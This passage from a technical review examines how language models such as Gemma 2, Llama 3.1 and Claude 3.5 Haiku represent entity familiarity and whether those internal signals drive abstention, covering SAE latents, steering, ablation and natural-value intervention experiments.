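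They then took the residual-stream vector at the last token of each name. Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs, supplied a dictionary for every layer. Each latent in these SAEs has a learned threshold and stays at exactly zero below it, so on any given name it is either active or inactive. The separation score for unknown entities compares how often a latent is active on the two groups:

s(unknown) = f(unknown) − f(known),

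where f is the share of names in the group on which the latent is active. The score for known entities is the same difference with the sign reversed. A latent that was active on 70% of unknown players and 10% of known players, for example, would have an unknown score of 0.6 for players.

A latent could score well on players just by responding to obscure basketball teams. To avoid selecting such a latent, the researchers took each latent's lowest score across the four entity types and chose the latent whose lowest score was highest. A latent with 0.6 on players, films and songs but 0.1 on cities would rank below one with 0.4 on everything. They also excluded latents that were active on more than 2% of random tokens from general text. This left one known-entity latent and one unknown-entity latent per model.

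In Gemma 2 2B, the best separation scores rose through the early layers, peaked around layer 9 and then levelled off. The worst-case scores rose similarly, so the latents that work across all four entity types are mostly in the middle layers. Che and Li locate the two top-scoring latents a little after the peak, with the known-entity latent in layer 13 and the unknown-entity latent in layer 15. The most general latents are also in the middle layers in two larger models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, the latter of which has a separate collection of SAEs.

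### What makes them active

The known-entity latent responds to Michael Jordan, *12 Angry Men* and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine". The unknown-entity latent responds to "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". A detector of odd spelling could pick out "Joordan" but not "Turquoise Submarine", which is made of ordinary English words but isn't a Beatles song. Ferrando and colleagues also ran the latents on sentences written by a language model about companies, monuments and invented places such as the Myroskian Sea, and judged the latents to be highly general.

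For a test that doesn't depend on their own labels, they used the titles of 283 songs released after August 2024, which they give as the models' knowledge cutoff. The last column below is a lower bound calculated from the other two. The true value is higher if both latents were active on some of the same titles.

| Model | Known-entity latent active | Unknown-entity latent active | Neither active |
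|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 6% | 53% | at least 41% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 55% | at least 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.4% | 76% | at least 10.6% |

The difference goes in the expected direction in all three models. But the unknown-entity latent in Gemma 2 2B does not activate on almost half of the songs, even though the model should have no information about them. The researchers point out that some titles may have appeared in the pre-training data, because new songs often reuse old titles. The title alone does not indicate to the model that such a song is new.

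On a large sample of web text, Ferrando and colleagues found almost no correlation between a latent's activation and the probability the model had given to the token. In Gemma 2 2B, the correlation was 0.067 for the known-entity latent and 0.000 for the unknown-entity latent. These results suggest that the latents don't track how predictable a word is, even though the last word of a familiar title, such as "Men" after "12 Angry", is usually easier to predict than the last word of an unfamiliar one.

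This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the unknown-entity latent is active on only 0.5% of tokens. Even if those tokens were a full standard deviation less predictable than the rest, the correlation between an on/off signal that rare and predictability would be only about 0.07 in magnitude. The researchers report that tokens which activate the latent tend to be less predictable, although they call the effect modest. Comparing known and unknown names that are equally predictable would be a better test, but fame would still be a confound, as it is for probes.

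### Steering the chat model

Ferrando and colleagues found the latents using only the base model, but to study abstention they needed a model that sometimes abstains. They switched to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B and turned the sentences into questions, such as who directed *12 Angry Men*. For 100 questions about unknown entities, they added a latent's direction to the residual stream at the last token of the entity's name and at the template tokens that end the user's message. They counted refusals by searching the replies for stock phrases, such as ones about lacking access to real-time information.

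Steering with the unknown-entity latent made the model decline almost every question across all four entity types. It also made the model decline a question about a well-known basketball player. Steering with the known-entity latent made the model decline slightly less often, and led it to invent facts about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it otherwise declines to discuss.

The researchers used strengths between 400 and 550, which made the added vector about twice as long as the residual-stream vector it was added to. To check whether any vector of this size would have the same effect, they repeated the experiment with ten randomly chosen latents at the same layer and strength.

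In replies to a single question, the effect of steering depends on its strength. The player Leo Barnhorst is an unknown entity for Gemma 2 2B, and without steering the model gives his birthplace as Berlin.

| Strength | Reply |
|---|---|
| 0 | Born in Berlin, Germany |
| 100 | Born in Germany |
| 200 and 300 | No access to real-time information |
| 400 | Could not find any information about him |
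| 500 | Describes him as a professional soccer player |
| 600 | Unable to give his birthplace |
| 700 | Asks for the correct spelling of his name |
| 800 to 1,000 | Stray characters, then a soccer player called "Leo Barnhart" |

The model starts to decline at less than half the strength used in the main experiment, so the result doesn't depend on the most extreme settings. But stronger steering doesn't always increase declining, since at a strength of 500, within the range the researchers chose, the model starts inventing things again. Che and Li later reproduced a large steering effect with the same latent but found hardly any change in how often the model declined at values the latent takes on ordinary questions.

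Ferrando and colleagues also tried the opposite intervention, removing the direction from the model's weights. For a direction d of length 1, written as a row vector, they replaced every matrix W that writes to the residual stream with

W − W dᵀ d.

This subtracts the part of each row of W that lies along d, so no component of the model can write in that direction. The edited model declined far fewer of the unknown questions. This is better evidence than steering that declining normally depends on the direction, because it does not force an unusually large value into the model. However, it removes the direction at every token and layer, along with the part of any other feature that lies along it. The steering results of Itai and colleagues make it plausible that the direction overlaps with a general disposition to decline. If it does, removing it would reduce declining whether or not the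 model was using information about the entity. The ten random latents were a control only for steering, so they don't show how much declining would fall after removing some other direction.

Results in the other two models were similar but weaker. In Gemma 2 9B, steering and removal changed how often the model declined to answer, in the same directions as in the 2B model. The chat version of Llama 3.1 8B already declined most questions about unknown entities, so the researchers also tested it on known ones. Steering with the unknown-entity latent made the model decline more often, and removing that latent's direction made it decline less often, but steering with the known-entity latent did not reduce how often it declined.

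### A possible effect on recall

The unknown-entity latent may be useful even in a base model that never declines to answer. Ferrando and colleagues found that Gemma 2 completes a sentence about a known entity in two stages, as earlier researchers had found in other models. First, attention heads, which move information between tokens, gather the parts of the entity's name into its last token. Later heads then move the entity's attributes from that token to the end of the sentence, where the model predicts the next word.

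They located these heads with activation patching, which saves an internal vector while the model processes a known entity, inserts it at the same place while the model processes an unknown one, and measures how far the prediction moves towards the known entity's answer. Two heads stood out in Gemma 2 2B, one in layer 18 and one in layer 20. Both heads raise the probability of words such as "Clippers", "Raptors" and "NBA" when the name is Kawhi Leonard, and "reggae" and "Jamaica" for the song "Boombastic". They also pay more attention to known entities than to unknown ones.

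A head's attention from the end of the sentence to the name depends on a query vector q, computed at the end, and a key vector k, computed at the name. The weight is proportional to

exp(q·k / √m),

where m is the length of the two vectors. Steering adds αd to the residual stream at the name. If W_K is the matrix that produces the keys, this changes the exponent by α(q·W_K d)/√m, leaving aside the normalization that the model applies first. When q·W_K d is negative, the head pays less attention to the name and so retrieves less from it. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that the latents influence attention through the keys in this way.

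Steering changed attention as the proposal predicts. The unknown-entity latent reduced attention to the name even when the entity was known, and the known-entity latent increased it. The steering strengths, 100 for the Gemma models and 20 for Llama, were much lower than in the experiments on declining to answer. The researchers compared each latent with ten random ones on 100 prompts. The known-entity latent increased attention significantly more than the random latents in all ten comparisons for both Gemma models and in seven for Llama. The unknown-entity latent reduced attention significantly more in nine comparisons for Gemma 2 2B and all ten for Llama, but in only one for Gemma 2 9B. In that model, the second-best unknown-entity latent reduced attention significantly more in nine comparisons.

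Lower attention to the name would explain why the model fails to find a birth date, but not why it declines to answer instead of making one up. Something else must connect the unfamiliar name, or the failure to retrieve anything about it, to declining. Under the reuse hypothesis, abstention training supplies this connection, but the attention experiments don't locate it. In Gemma 2 9B, steering with the top unknown-entity latent made the model decline more often but hardly affected attention. The two effects may therefore be partly separate, although the difference in steering strength makes them hard to compare.

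The latents also have some influence on the model's answer when it is asked directly whether it knows an entity. Ferrando and colleagues asked, "Are you sure you know the movie…? Answer yes or no", and measured the score of "Yes" minus the score of "No". Steering known entities with the unknown-entity latent lowered this difference, and steering unknown entities with the known-entity latent raised it slightly. Without steering, the model already leaned towards "Yes" for entities it did not know, so a model's claims about what it knows are evidently a poor guide to what its entity-recognition signal contains.

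### A latent that predicts wrong answers

A model can recognize an entity and still answer a question about it incorrectly, so Ferrando and colleagues also looked for a signal of the model's confidence in its answer. They used the chat version of the original Gemma 2B, an older model than Gemma 2 2B, because an SAE trained on that chat version was available. They dropped every question that the model declined, which left only right and wrong answers. The test included no players because the model declined almost all questions about them.

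For the remaining questions, they read the latents at a template token just before the reply. They scored each latent by the difference between its average activation before correct and before wrong answers, divided by the standard error of that difference. They again favored latents that scored well even on their worst entity type. The best latent distinguished correct from wrong answers in the test set with an AUROC of 0.73.

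On ordinary web text, this latent is active in sentences about things that nobody has disclosed or established, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation or a game release with its platforms "TBA". It seems to represent the general idea that something is unknown. A model might apply that idea to its own ignorance, but the latent is not obviously a measure of self-knowledge, since it also responds to facts that are unknown to people. This overlap between what people don't know and what the model doesn't know could help explain why an abstention-tuned model sometimes says that a fact is not known when only the model doesn't know it.

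The model gave every wrong answer in this experiment instead of declining. The latent therefore carries some information about upcoming errors that the chat model did not fully act on, and further training could in principle use it. But because the SAE learned its dictionary from the chat model, the result does not show that the signal existed before chat training.

### From the base model to the chat model

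The Gemma Scope SAEs behind the entity latents were trained on the base model's activations on pre-training text, so the directions must have existed before chat training. The same directions affect whether the chat model declines to answer. Chat training explicitly taught the model to decline, since Google's Gemma 2 report mentions including data that encourage refusals in order to reduce hallucination. Ferrando and colleagues therefore suggest that chat training repurposed the entity-recognition mechanism, and they connect this result with earlier evidence that fine-tuning often reuses a model's existing mechanisms.

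Concluding from shared directions that training repurposed them assumes that a direction still carries the same information after training. Steering alone cannot establish this, because steering along an old direction could make the chat model decline even if the model no longer used that direction to represent information about entities. The removal experiment makes that possibility less likely, since removing an unused direction would have had no effect.

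The argument also assumes that the base model did not already have the connection. Its pre-training text presumably includes many statements that no information about some person is available, and an unfamiliar name might already make such statements slightly more likely. In that case, chat training may have strengthened an existing connection or only made the model more likely to decline in general. Distinguishing these possibilities requires measuring the connection before and after chat training, which Ferrando and colleagues did not do.

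They also searched for entity latents only in dictionaries learned from the base model, so they had little chance of finding any new detector that chat training had built. Such a detector, perhaps one that responds to the wording of questions about obscure people, would have had no latent of its own in those dictionaries. It could still account for some of the refusals that remained after the unknown-entity direction was removed. Chat training can both reuse an old signal and create a new one in the same model, and a method that can detect only the old signals will tend to favor reuse as the explanation.

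Finally, along with abstention, chat training teaches the model the roles of user and assistant, a tone and a set of safety rules, any of which could change how it responds to an unfamiliar name. The result makes the reuse hypothesis plausible for Gemma's chat training as a whole, but it does not isolate the effect of the examples in which the model declines to answer.

### Declining as the default in Claude 3.5 Haiku

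In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied what determines whether Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question. They built a replacement model that approximates Haiku's internal computation with 30 million sparsely active features, similar to SAE latents. For a given prompt, they could then graph which features increase or reduce the activity of others. Because the graph describes the replacement model rather than Haiku, they tested its main connections by changing the same features in Haiku itself.

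The researchers tested Haiku with an unfamiliar name, Michael Batkin. When they gave it the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", without the usual human and assistant markers, it continued with "Pickleball". When a user asked which sport Batkin plays, Haiku apologized and said that it could not find a definitive record of him. The weights were the same in both cases, so an unfamiliar name is not enough to make Haiku decline, and the conversation format also plays a part.

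In the graph, a group of "can't answer" features promotes the apology. These features receive input from others that are active on nearly any conversation between a human and the assistant, so declining is Haiku's default response to any question. A group of "unknown name" features strengthens this default. They receive input from the name's tokens and from a general feature for first names, which suggests that they too are active by default whenever a name appears.

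Recognizing an entity counteracts these defaults. If the question is about Michael Jordan, features specific to him activate "known answer" and "known entity" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features, and Haiku answers "Basketball". On this account, Haiku declines the question about Batkin mainly because nothing suppresses the "can't answer" features.

To test this, Lindsey and colleagues activated the "known answer" features while Haiku processed the question about Batkin. At five times the reference activation, the probability that the reply would begin with "I", the first word of the apology, fell from 99.7% to 9%, and "Chess" became the most likely answer at 51%. When they suppressed the same features in the question about Jordan, Haiku sometimes answered with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" instead of a sport. Activating the "can't answer" features at 20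 times the reference level made an apology (54%) more likely than "Basketball" (34%).

Activating the "unknown name" features did not make Haiku decline the question about Jordan, even at 20 times the reference level, which does not fit the proposed circuit. More generally, the researchers needed strengths far above the features' activations on the original prompts, and they infer that the circuit is only part of the explanation. They gained satisfying insight from their graphs for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe the published cases as a biased sample of successes. Their account is more detailed than the experiments on Gemma but covers far fewer questions.

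The same circuit can explain some hallucinations. When Haiku was asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher, it gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. It declined when asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher. Several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features were active for Karpathy, although more weakly than for Jordan, and none of the "known answer" features were active for Batson.

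Lindsey and colleagues found that strongly suppressing the "known answer" features eventually made Haiku decline the question about Karpathy. Activating them for the question about Batson made it hallucinate, and at a high strength it credited him with an invented book called *The Batson Principle*.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, describes such an error as a misfire that can occur when Claude recognizes a name but has no other information about the person. The Karpathy error is less extreme, since Haiku evidently had enough information about his field to pick a plausible paper, but not the fact that the user asked for. In this report's terms, an entity-recognition signal had taken the place of an answer-confidence signal.

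### Two ways to connect knowledge to declining

The studies suggest two different mechanisms. In the first, the model declines to answer by default, and a signal of knowledge suppresses that default. In the second, the model answers unless a signal of unfamiliarity makes it decline. Both mechanisms produce the same behavior when an input activates exactly one of the two signals, but they behave differently when it activates neither or both.

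A simplified calculation with invented numbers illustrates this. Let K be 1 when the "known" signal is active and 0 otherwise, and let U be the same for the "unknown" signal. Suppose the probability of declining is sigmoid(4 − 8K) in the first wiring and sigmoid(−4 + 8U) in the second.

| Active signals | Knowledge switches declining off | Unfamiliarity switches declining on |
|---|---|---|
| "Known" only | 1.8% | 1.8% |
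| "Unknown" only | 98.2% | 98.2% |
| Neither | 98.2% | 1.8% |
| Both | 1.8% | 98.2% |

Inputs that activate neither signal are common, if the two Gemma latents are a fair measure. At least 41% of the new song titles activated neither latent in Gemma 2 2B. A model with the first wiring would decline questions about these songs, while a model with the second would make up an artist or an album. But when the "known" signal does not activate, a model with the first wiring also declines questions it knows the answer to.

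Neither wiring prevents the Karpathy error. In the first, a familiar name allows the model to answer, and in the second, a familiar name does not activate the "unknown" signal.

The Gemma results fit the second wiring better. Steering with the unknown-entity latent made the model decline in almost every case, and removing its direction greatly reduced declining, while steering with the known-entity latent had only a slight effect. The known-entity latent's failure to reduce declining in Llama is stronger evidence, because Llama already declined most questions about unknown entities without steering. In Haiku, by contrast, activating the "known answer" features made the model answer, but activating the "unknown name" features did not make it decline.

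These differences may not reflect how the models' circuits actually differ. Ferrando and colleagues steered with one latent at a time, whereas Lindsey and colleagues changed whole groups of features. A single known-entity latent may capture too little of what the model recognizes to overcome its tendency to decline. Haiku's circuit is also not purely of the first kind, since its "unknown name" features promote declining. These features seem to be active when a name is present and no recognition signal suppresses them. If so, unfamiliarity would be mostly the absence of recognition, not something the model detects separately.

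Both wirings are compatible with the reuse hypothesis, but training would have to do different things in each. If unfamiliarity triggers declining, training can leave the model's general tendency to decline low and strengthen the link from an existing "unknown" signal. If declining is the default, training has to create that default and let existing "known" signals override it. Haiku's guess of "Pickleball" outside the chat format suggests that its default is tied to the assistant role, which is itself a product of training. Lindsey and colleagues did not trace the circuit in an earlier version of the model, so the signals that suppress the default could predate it or have developed with it.

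## Whether models use these signals at natural values

The steering experiments on Gemma and Haiku pushed features well beyond their usual strength. The reuse hypothesis depends on what these features do at the values they take on ordinary questions, because those are the only values that occur in a deployed model.

### What a strong push can do

The vector that Ferrando and colleagues added to Gemma's residual stream was about twice as long as the vector already there. Che and Li measured how this changes the unknown-entity latent in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. An SAE has an encoder, which computes a latent's value from the residual stream, and a decoder, which supplies the latent's direction. For this latent the two are only partly aligned, so adding one unit of the decoder direction raises the latent's value by about 0.2825, and a steering strength of 400 raises it by about 113.

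On 400 ordinary questions about unknown entities, the median reading was 4.8 and the highest was 31.7. Steering raised the median to 117.8, which is 3.7 times the highest natural value.

A large push matters because many units in a transformer do almost nothing until their input crosses a threshold. Suppose a hypothetical later unit computes max(0, z − 50) from the latent's reading z and makes an apology more likely. Ordinary questions never activate it because z stays below 32, but at z = 117.8 its output is 67.8 and the model declines. The latent would then have caused the model to decline through a mechanism that it never uses without the push.

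### Installation, removal and rescue

Che and Li avoid this problem by giving a feature only values that it takes on natural inputs. They pair a question about a known entity, c₀, with a question of the same type about an unknown entity, c₁. The feature's natural values on the two questions are Z₀ and Z₁. Y(c, z) is 1 if the model abstains on question c when the researchers set the feature to z, and 0 if it answers. The natural contrast is the ordinary difference in abstention, averaged over the pairs:

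Δ = E[Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y(c₀, Z₀)].

Installation puts the unknown entity's value into the question about the known entity, and removal does the reverse. Che and Li express the effect of each as a fraction of the natural contrast:

ρ(install) = E[Y(c₀, Z₁) − Y(c₀, Z₀)] / Δ

ρ(remove) = E[Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y(c₁, Z₀)] / Δ

For example, if a model abstains on 30% of known and 70% of unknown questions, Δ is 40 percentage points. If an installation raises abstention on the known questions from 30% to 40%, ρ is 0.25. A ρ of 1 would mean that the feature alone can reproduce the model's usual response to an unknown entity. Installation tests whether the feature is sufficient to produce that response, while removal tests whether the model depends on the feature.

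Downstream rescue also tests whether the model depends on a feature. Che and Li edit an early layer so that the model abstains less on unknown entities. They then restore the feature's natural value at a later layer, leaving the early edit in place. The share of the lost abstention that returns indicates how much of the early edit's effect passed through the feature. Removal and rescue can each miss a feature that the model uses, so they take the larger result as their measure of use.

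These tests give some features high scores. Che and Li applied them to 147 SAE features that track whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural in Pythia, a model with only 70 million parameters. Installation and removal each accounted for about 95% of the model's preference for the matching verb, and rescue accounted for 88%. In Gemma 2 2B, they tested a direction for obeying an instruction to refuse. Setting this direction to the average value it takes on such instructions raised the refusal rate by 29 percentage points on 100 prompts, so natural values can be enough to change Gemma's behavior.

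### The published latents at ordinary strength

Che and Li first confirmed the original findings about Gemma's entity latents. On 800 entities not used to choose the latents, the known-entity latent separated known from unknown entities with an AUROC of 0.874, and the unknown-entity latent did so with an AUROC of 0.745. Steering with the unknown-entity latent at a strength of 400 raised abstention on 400 questions from 33.0% to 79.0%. Che and Li had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra classify the replies, and its labels had a balanced accuracy of 0.94 against human judgments. The original method, which counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, would have put the steered rate at 92.3%.

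They then set the latent to a fixed value, at the last token of the name only, on 400 new questions about unknown entities.

| Unknown-entity latent | Abstention |
|---|---|
| Left alone (median 4.8) | 37.0% |
| Set to a high natural value (15.5) | 38.5% |
| Set to the value that steering reaches (117.8) | 49.0% |

The high natural value, near the 95th percentile of the latent's ordinary readings, added 1.5 points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 4.2, so the true effect may be zero. The extreme value added 12 points.

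Even the extreme value had a much smaller effect than the 46 points from steering, although both bring the latent to about the same level at the name. Steering also adds the vector at every token after the name, up to the end of the prompt, so most of its effect probably comes from those later tokens.

All of these questions were about unknown entities, for which the latent is often already active, so installing a natural value could add little. Installing it in questions about known entities is a fairer test. Che and Li ran this test on 148 pairs. Without any edit, Gemma abstained on 30.4% of the known questions and 58.1% of the unknown ones, a difference of 27.7 points.

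| Latent | Installation (95% interval) | Removal (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity | 0.12 (−0.10 to 0.34) | 0.07 (−0.12 to 0.29) |
| Known-entity | 0.05 (−0.15 to 0.24) | 0.20 (0.00 to 0.39) |

None of these effects is clearly different from zero. But with only 148 pairs, the intervals are wide, and either latent could account for up to about a third of the contrast. Neither is likely to account for most of it alone.

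The natural values also differ less between known and unknown entities than the latents' names suggest. Within a pair, the unknown-entity latent averaged 4.6 units higher for the unknown entity, slightly less than one standard deviation. A difference that small can have a large effect on abstention only if the chance of declining rises steeply with the latent's value, and for this latent it evidently doesn't.

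Another test measured accuracy instead of abstention, using two names for the same thing, such as the game *Battlefield Play4Free* and its abbreviation "BFP4F". On 500 pairs of questions, using the common name instead of the rare one raised accuracy by 11.2 points and increased the known-entity latent's value. Che and Li then asked the rare-name questions while copying in internal values from the common-name versions. Copying the entire residual-stream vector at the name raised accuracy by 10.6 points, nearly the full gain, while copying only the latent's value changed accuracy by −0.2 points.

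The information that helps recall is therefore present at the name, but this latent doesn't carry it. This weakens Ferrando and colleagues' proposal that the entity latents regulate recall by changing attention. Their steering did change attention, but the latent's natural variation has no measurable effect on whether the model finds the answer.

### Directions instead of single latents

An SAE may split one signal among many latents, so Che and Li also tested directions fitted to the whole residual stream. For both Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, they took the difference between the average layer 15 vectors of known and unknown entities at the last token of the name. They computed this difference using entities that did not appear in the test. The percentages in the table are abstention rates.

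| | Llama 3.1 8B (400 pairs) | Gemma 2 2B (148 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Known question, no edit | 30.0% | 30.4% |
| Known question, "unknown" value installed | 70.0% | 37.8% |
| Unknown question, "unknown" value removed | 71.8% | 41.2% |
| Unknown question, no edit | 74.8% | 58.1% |
| ρ(install) | 0.89 | 0.27 |
| ρ(remove) | 0.07 | 0.61 |
| Rescue | 0.26 | 0.09 |

Setting the direction to the value it takes for an unfamiliar name is almost enough to make Llama treat a familiar entity as unfamiliar. This is the best evidence so far that a knowledge signal can produce abstention at its ordinary strength. But removing that value from questions about unknown entities hardly reduces abstention, so Llama must have other information that leads it to decline.

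In Gemma, removing the direction eliminates more than half of the contrast, so abstention depends on the information the direction carries. Installing it has less effect, so an unfamiliar name must also change something else before Gemma declines to answer.

Either different circuits or just different thresholds could produce this pattern in the two models. Suppose the signal has two equal parts, the direction X and everything else Y, each 1 for an unknown entity and 0 for a known one. Let the probability of declining be sigmoid(6(X + Y) − c), where c sets the threshold. These numbers are again invented.

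| Threshold c | Neither part "unknown" | One part "unknown" | Both parts "unknown" | ρ(install) | ρ(remove) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.7% | 95.3% | 99.99% | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 0.2% | 50% | 99.8% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.01% | 4.7% | 95.3% | 0.05 | 0.95 |

X carries exactly half of the signal in every row. When the threshold is low, either part is enough to make the model decline, so installation has a large effect and removal a small one, as in Llama. When the threshold is high, the model declines only if both parts are present, so installation has a small effect and removal a large one, as in Gemma.

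The published counts fit this account in one respect. If X and Y matter equally, installing X in a known question should give the same abstention rate as removing it from an unknown one, because each edit leaves only one of the two at "unknown". The rates are close, at 70.0% and 71.8% in Llama and 37.8% and 41.2% in Gemma. Che and Li do not draw this inference, and two details of the Llama results do not fit the account well. Llama never abstains on more than about 75% of the questions, so it would have to answer some questions whatever the signal. A low threshold also predicts that restoring the direction would bring back almost all the lost abstentions, but when Che and Li's early edit reduced Llama's abstentions from 299 to 249, restoring it brought back only 13 of the lost 50.

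Abstention training that only lowered the threshold could therefore make installation look stronger and removal look weaker, even if the model still used the same signals. Comparing models before and after training requires both tests.

### What a weak result leaves open

A small effect from removing a feature is poor evidence that the model ignores it. Che and Li cite earlier experiments in which later parts of a network compensated for damage to earlier parts, and such compensation could hide a feature's contribution. Removing the natural value of their own refusal direction at one token and layer, for example, lowered refusals by 6 points, but erasing the direction at every token and layer lowered them by 45.

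This also helps reconcile Che and Li's results with those of Ferrando and colleagues, who made Gemma decline far less often by removing the unknown-entity direction from its weights. That edit affects the whole network, whereas Che and Li changed a single token in a single layer. The model may pick up the same information at other tokens, including the template tokens that steering also changes. Che and Li did not test natural values across all of these tokens at once, so the latent may matter more than their results suggest.

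Their edits are not perfectly natural either. The latent's encoder and decoder are only partly aligned, so raising the reading by one unit means adding about 3.5 units of the decoder direction. This leaves the reading at a natural value but may make the rest of the vector unnatural. If anything, that should make a large effect more likely, so it does not explain the weak results for the latents.

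The abstention experiments also cover only two fairly small models, with 2 and 8 billion parameters. A weak result for one latent is little evidence about a signal spread over many. In Gemma, the fitted direction had a larger effect than either latent under both tests, which suggests that the latents capture only part of what the model uses. However, the direction also includes anything else that differs between known and unknown entities, such as fame, so its effects may not come from knowledge alone.

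### Familiarity and the decision to decline

*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) studied twelve chat models with questions in Polish about athletes, writers, musicians and cities. Probes at the last token of the prompt separated real from invented entities in all four model families. In the models with extra training on Polish, the probe's score also rose with an entity's popularity. The score's average correlation with Wikipedia page views was 0.57 for Bielik 11B, a Polish model, and 0.09 for Google's Gemma 4 12B.

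Even so, Bielik never declined in 1,600 answers, and neither did the largest Qwen3 and PLLuM models in the study. Gemma 4 declined in 44% of its answers about real entities and 62% of those about invented ones. It also declined far more often about real people (52% to 64%) than about cities (3%). An internal familiarity signal evidently does not lead to abstention unless training has given the model some tendency to decline, and that tendency may apply only to some subjects.

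Brzezinka then steered Gemma 4 on questions about 42 well-known, 42 obscure and 42 invented athletes. The familiarity direction was the difference of means between the well-known athletes and the other two groups at layer 30 of the network. The added vector was

α · (‖h‖ / √3840) · d,

where ‖h‖ is the length of the residual-stream vector, 3,840 is its number of entries, and d has length 1.

| Athletes | No steering | α = +8 (towards familiar) | α = −24 (towards unfamiliar) |
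|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known | 24% declined | 0% | 100% |
| Obscure | 81% | 0% | not reported |
| Invented | 64% | 0% | not reported |

Refusals rose or fell steadily as the steering strength increased. When steering made the obscure and invented athletes seem familiar, Gemma 4 made up fluent biographies for them. Random directions of the same length never produced a Polish refusal and turned much of the output into nonsense.

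This steering is much gentler than in the first Gemma experiments. Since √3840 is about 62, a strength of 8 adds a vector 13% as long as the one already there, and a strength of 24 adds one 39% as long. But Brzezinka applied it at every position, including the words of the reply as the model wrote them, and did not check whether the projection onto the direction stayed within its natural range. He also estimated the direction from the same athletes he used to test the steering, although a version fitted on some athletes separated the others almost as well. He concludes that the direction can strongly steer refusals but that the experiment does not establish whether the model's natural familiarity signal contributes to the decision.

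His correlational results give some reason to doubt a simple link. Among the well-known athletes, an unsupervised measure of familiarity from a middle layer separated those Gemma 4 declined to answer about from the rest almost perfectly (AUROC 0.955), but the analysis included only seven declined athletes. Among the obscure and invented athletes, the middle-layer signal barely predicted which questions the model would decline (AUROC about 0.6), while probes on later layers predicted this well (AUROC 0.96 to 0.98). Yet steering along the familiarity direction completely controlled refusals in these groups too. Steering along a direction can therefore strongly affect a model's choice even when the direction's natural variation explains little of that choice.

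Brzezinka also extracted a refusal direction from layer 44 by comparing unfamiliar athletes the model declined to answer about with those it answered about. Steering away from refusal at a strength of 12 lowered the refusal rate for unfamiliar athletes from 73% to 36%. Steering towards refusal added only 5 to 7 points, and nothing for well-known athletes. The cosine between this direction and the familiarity direction was −0.14, so they are mostly distinct. One explanation is that the middle layers estimate familiarity and the later layers combine that estimate with other information, such as the type of subject, to decide whether to refuse. The experiment does not trace the connection between the estimate and the decision.

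### Detecting without controlling

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* goes further and argues that detecting invented entities and declining to answer are largely separate in Gemma 2 2B. It used 50 questions about invented places and works, such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?", and 50 about real ones. Besides the ordinary probe, it found an SAE latent at layer 22 that was active on 88% of the invented entities and none of the real ones. Amplifying this latent up to 50-fold did not change how often the model declined. Adding the difference-of-means direction between the two groups made the model invent more answers.

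They then compared two directions built from the model's output weights, which convert the residual stream into scores for possible next words. The "detection" direction points toward cautious openings such as "Unfortunately" and away from confident ones such as "The" or "Paris". The "refusal" direction points toward words such as "cannot" and "doesn't" and away from words such as "Yes". The cosine between the two directions was 0.12, compared with 1 for identical directions and typically about 0.02 for unrelated ones. In the four chat models they tested, it was between 0.12 and 0.20.

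This cosine depends partly on the choice of words. "It" counts as cautious in the first direction and as compliant in the second, which lowers the cosine, while "I" and "The" play the same role in both, which raises it. In the paper's own experiments, the cosine did not predict whether steering would work. Llama 3.2 1B had a similar cosine (0.20) but declined every question about an invented entity, so some signal that distinguishes real from invented entities must affect its refusals by another path.

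For the same reason, their comparison with the base model provides little evidence about abstention training. The cosine was 0.1197 before instruction tuning and 0.1200 after it, which shows only that tuning barely changed the relation between certain words in the output weights. The activations did change, with the real entities scoring higher on the "uncertain" side of the detection direction before tuning and the invented ones scoring higher after it. Training may have reused an existing direction in the output weights while changing what activates it.

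Rotating the detection direction 15 degrees towards the refusal direction may have done little to improve control. On 60 new questions about invented things, the rotated direction raised refusals from 40% to 73% when the name was obviously made up and from 13% to 60% when it sounded plausible, with one false refusal on 55 questions about real things. The paper presents this as partly bridging the gap between detection and control, but the unrotated direction was not tested on the new questions. In an earlier trial on 20 invented entities, the two directions produced refusal rates of 85% and 90%, a difference of one question.

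A single latent had no useful effect in a larger model either. *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* (Vicentino, 2026), a workshop paper, repeated the search for entity latents in Qwen3.6-27B. The best latent separated known from unknown entities with an AUROC of 0.814, compared with 0.887 for an ordinary probe, a difference within the margin of error. Steering with this latent did not make the model's refusals better match its knowledge.

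Switching off 200 latents at once, or 0.3% of the dictionary, made the model confabulate more. The effect on its behavior was four to eight standard deviations larger than for random sets of 200. However, when another language model graded the answers, wrong answers about known entities had risen from 62% to 77% and correct ones had fallen from 8% to 0%. Vicentino concludes that a larger effect than a random control is necessary but not sufficient to show that features regulate abstention. The same limitation applies to the first Gemma experiments, which used random latents as their main control for steering.

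*From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) suggests also checking whether the effect of steering grows with its strength. In an audit of SAE features on multiple-choice questions, the effect rose steadily with strength in only 51.8% of cases for selected features, compared with 46.6% for random ones.

### Answer confidence and abstention

Entity recognition is only one signal that abstention training could reuse. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether models use their confidence in a particular answer. They gave factual questions four answer options each and ran them in four phases.

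In the first phase, GPT-4o had to choose an answer. Its confidence was the probability it gave to the chosen option, rescaled to match its accuracy on separate questions. In the second phase, the same 1,000 questions had a fifth option for abstaining. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of them, and its confidence from the first phase predicted which ones. The standardized effect of confidence was about ten times that of the question's general difficulty, of its wording, or of how easily a search could find relevant text. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%.

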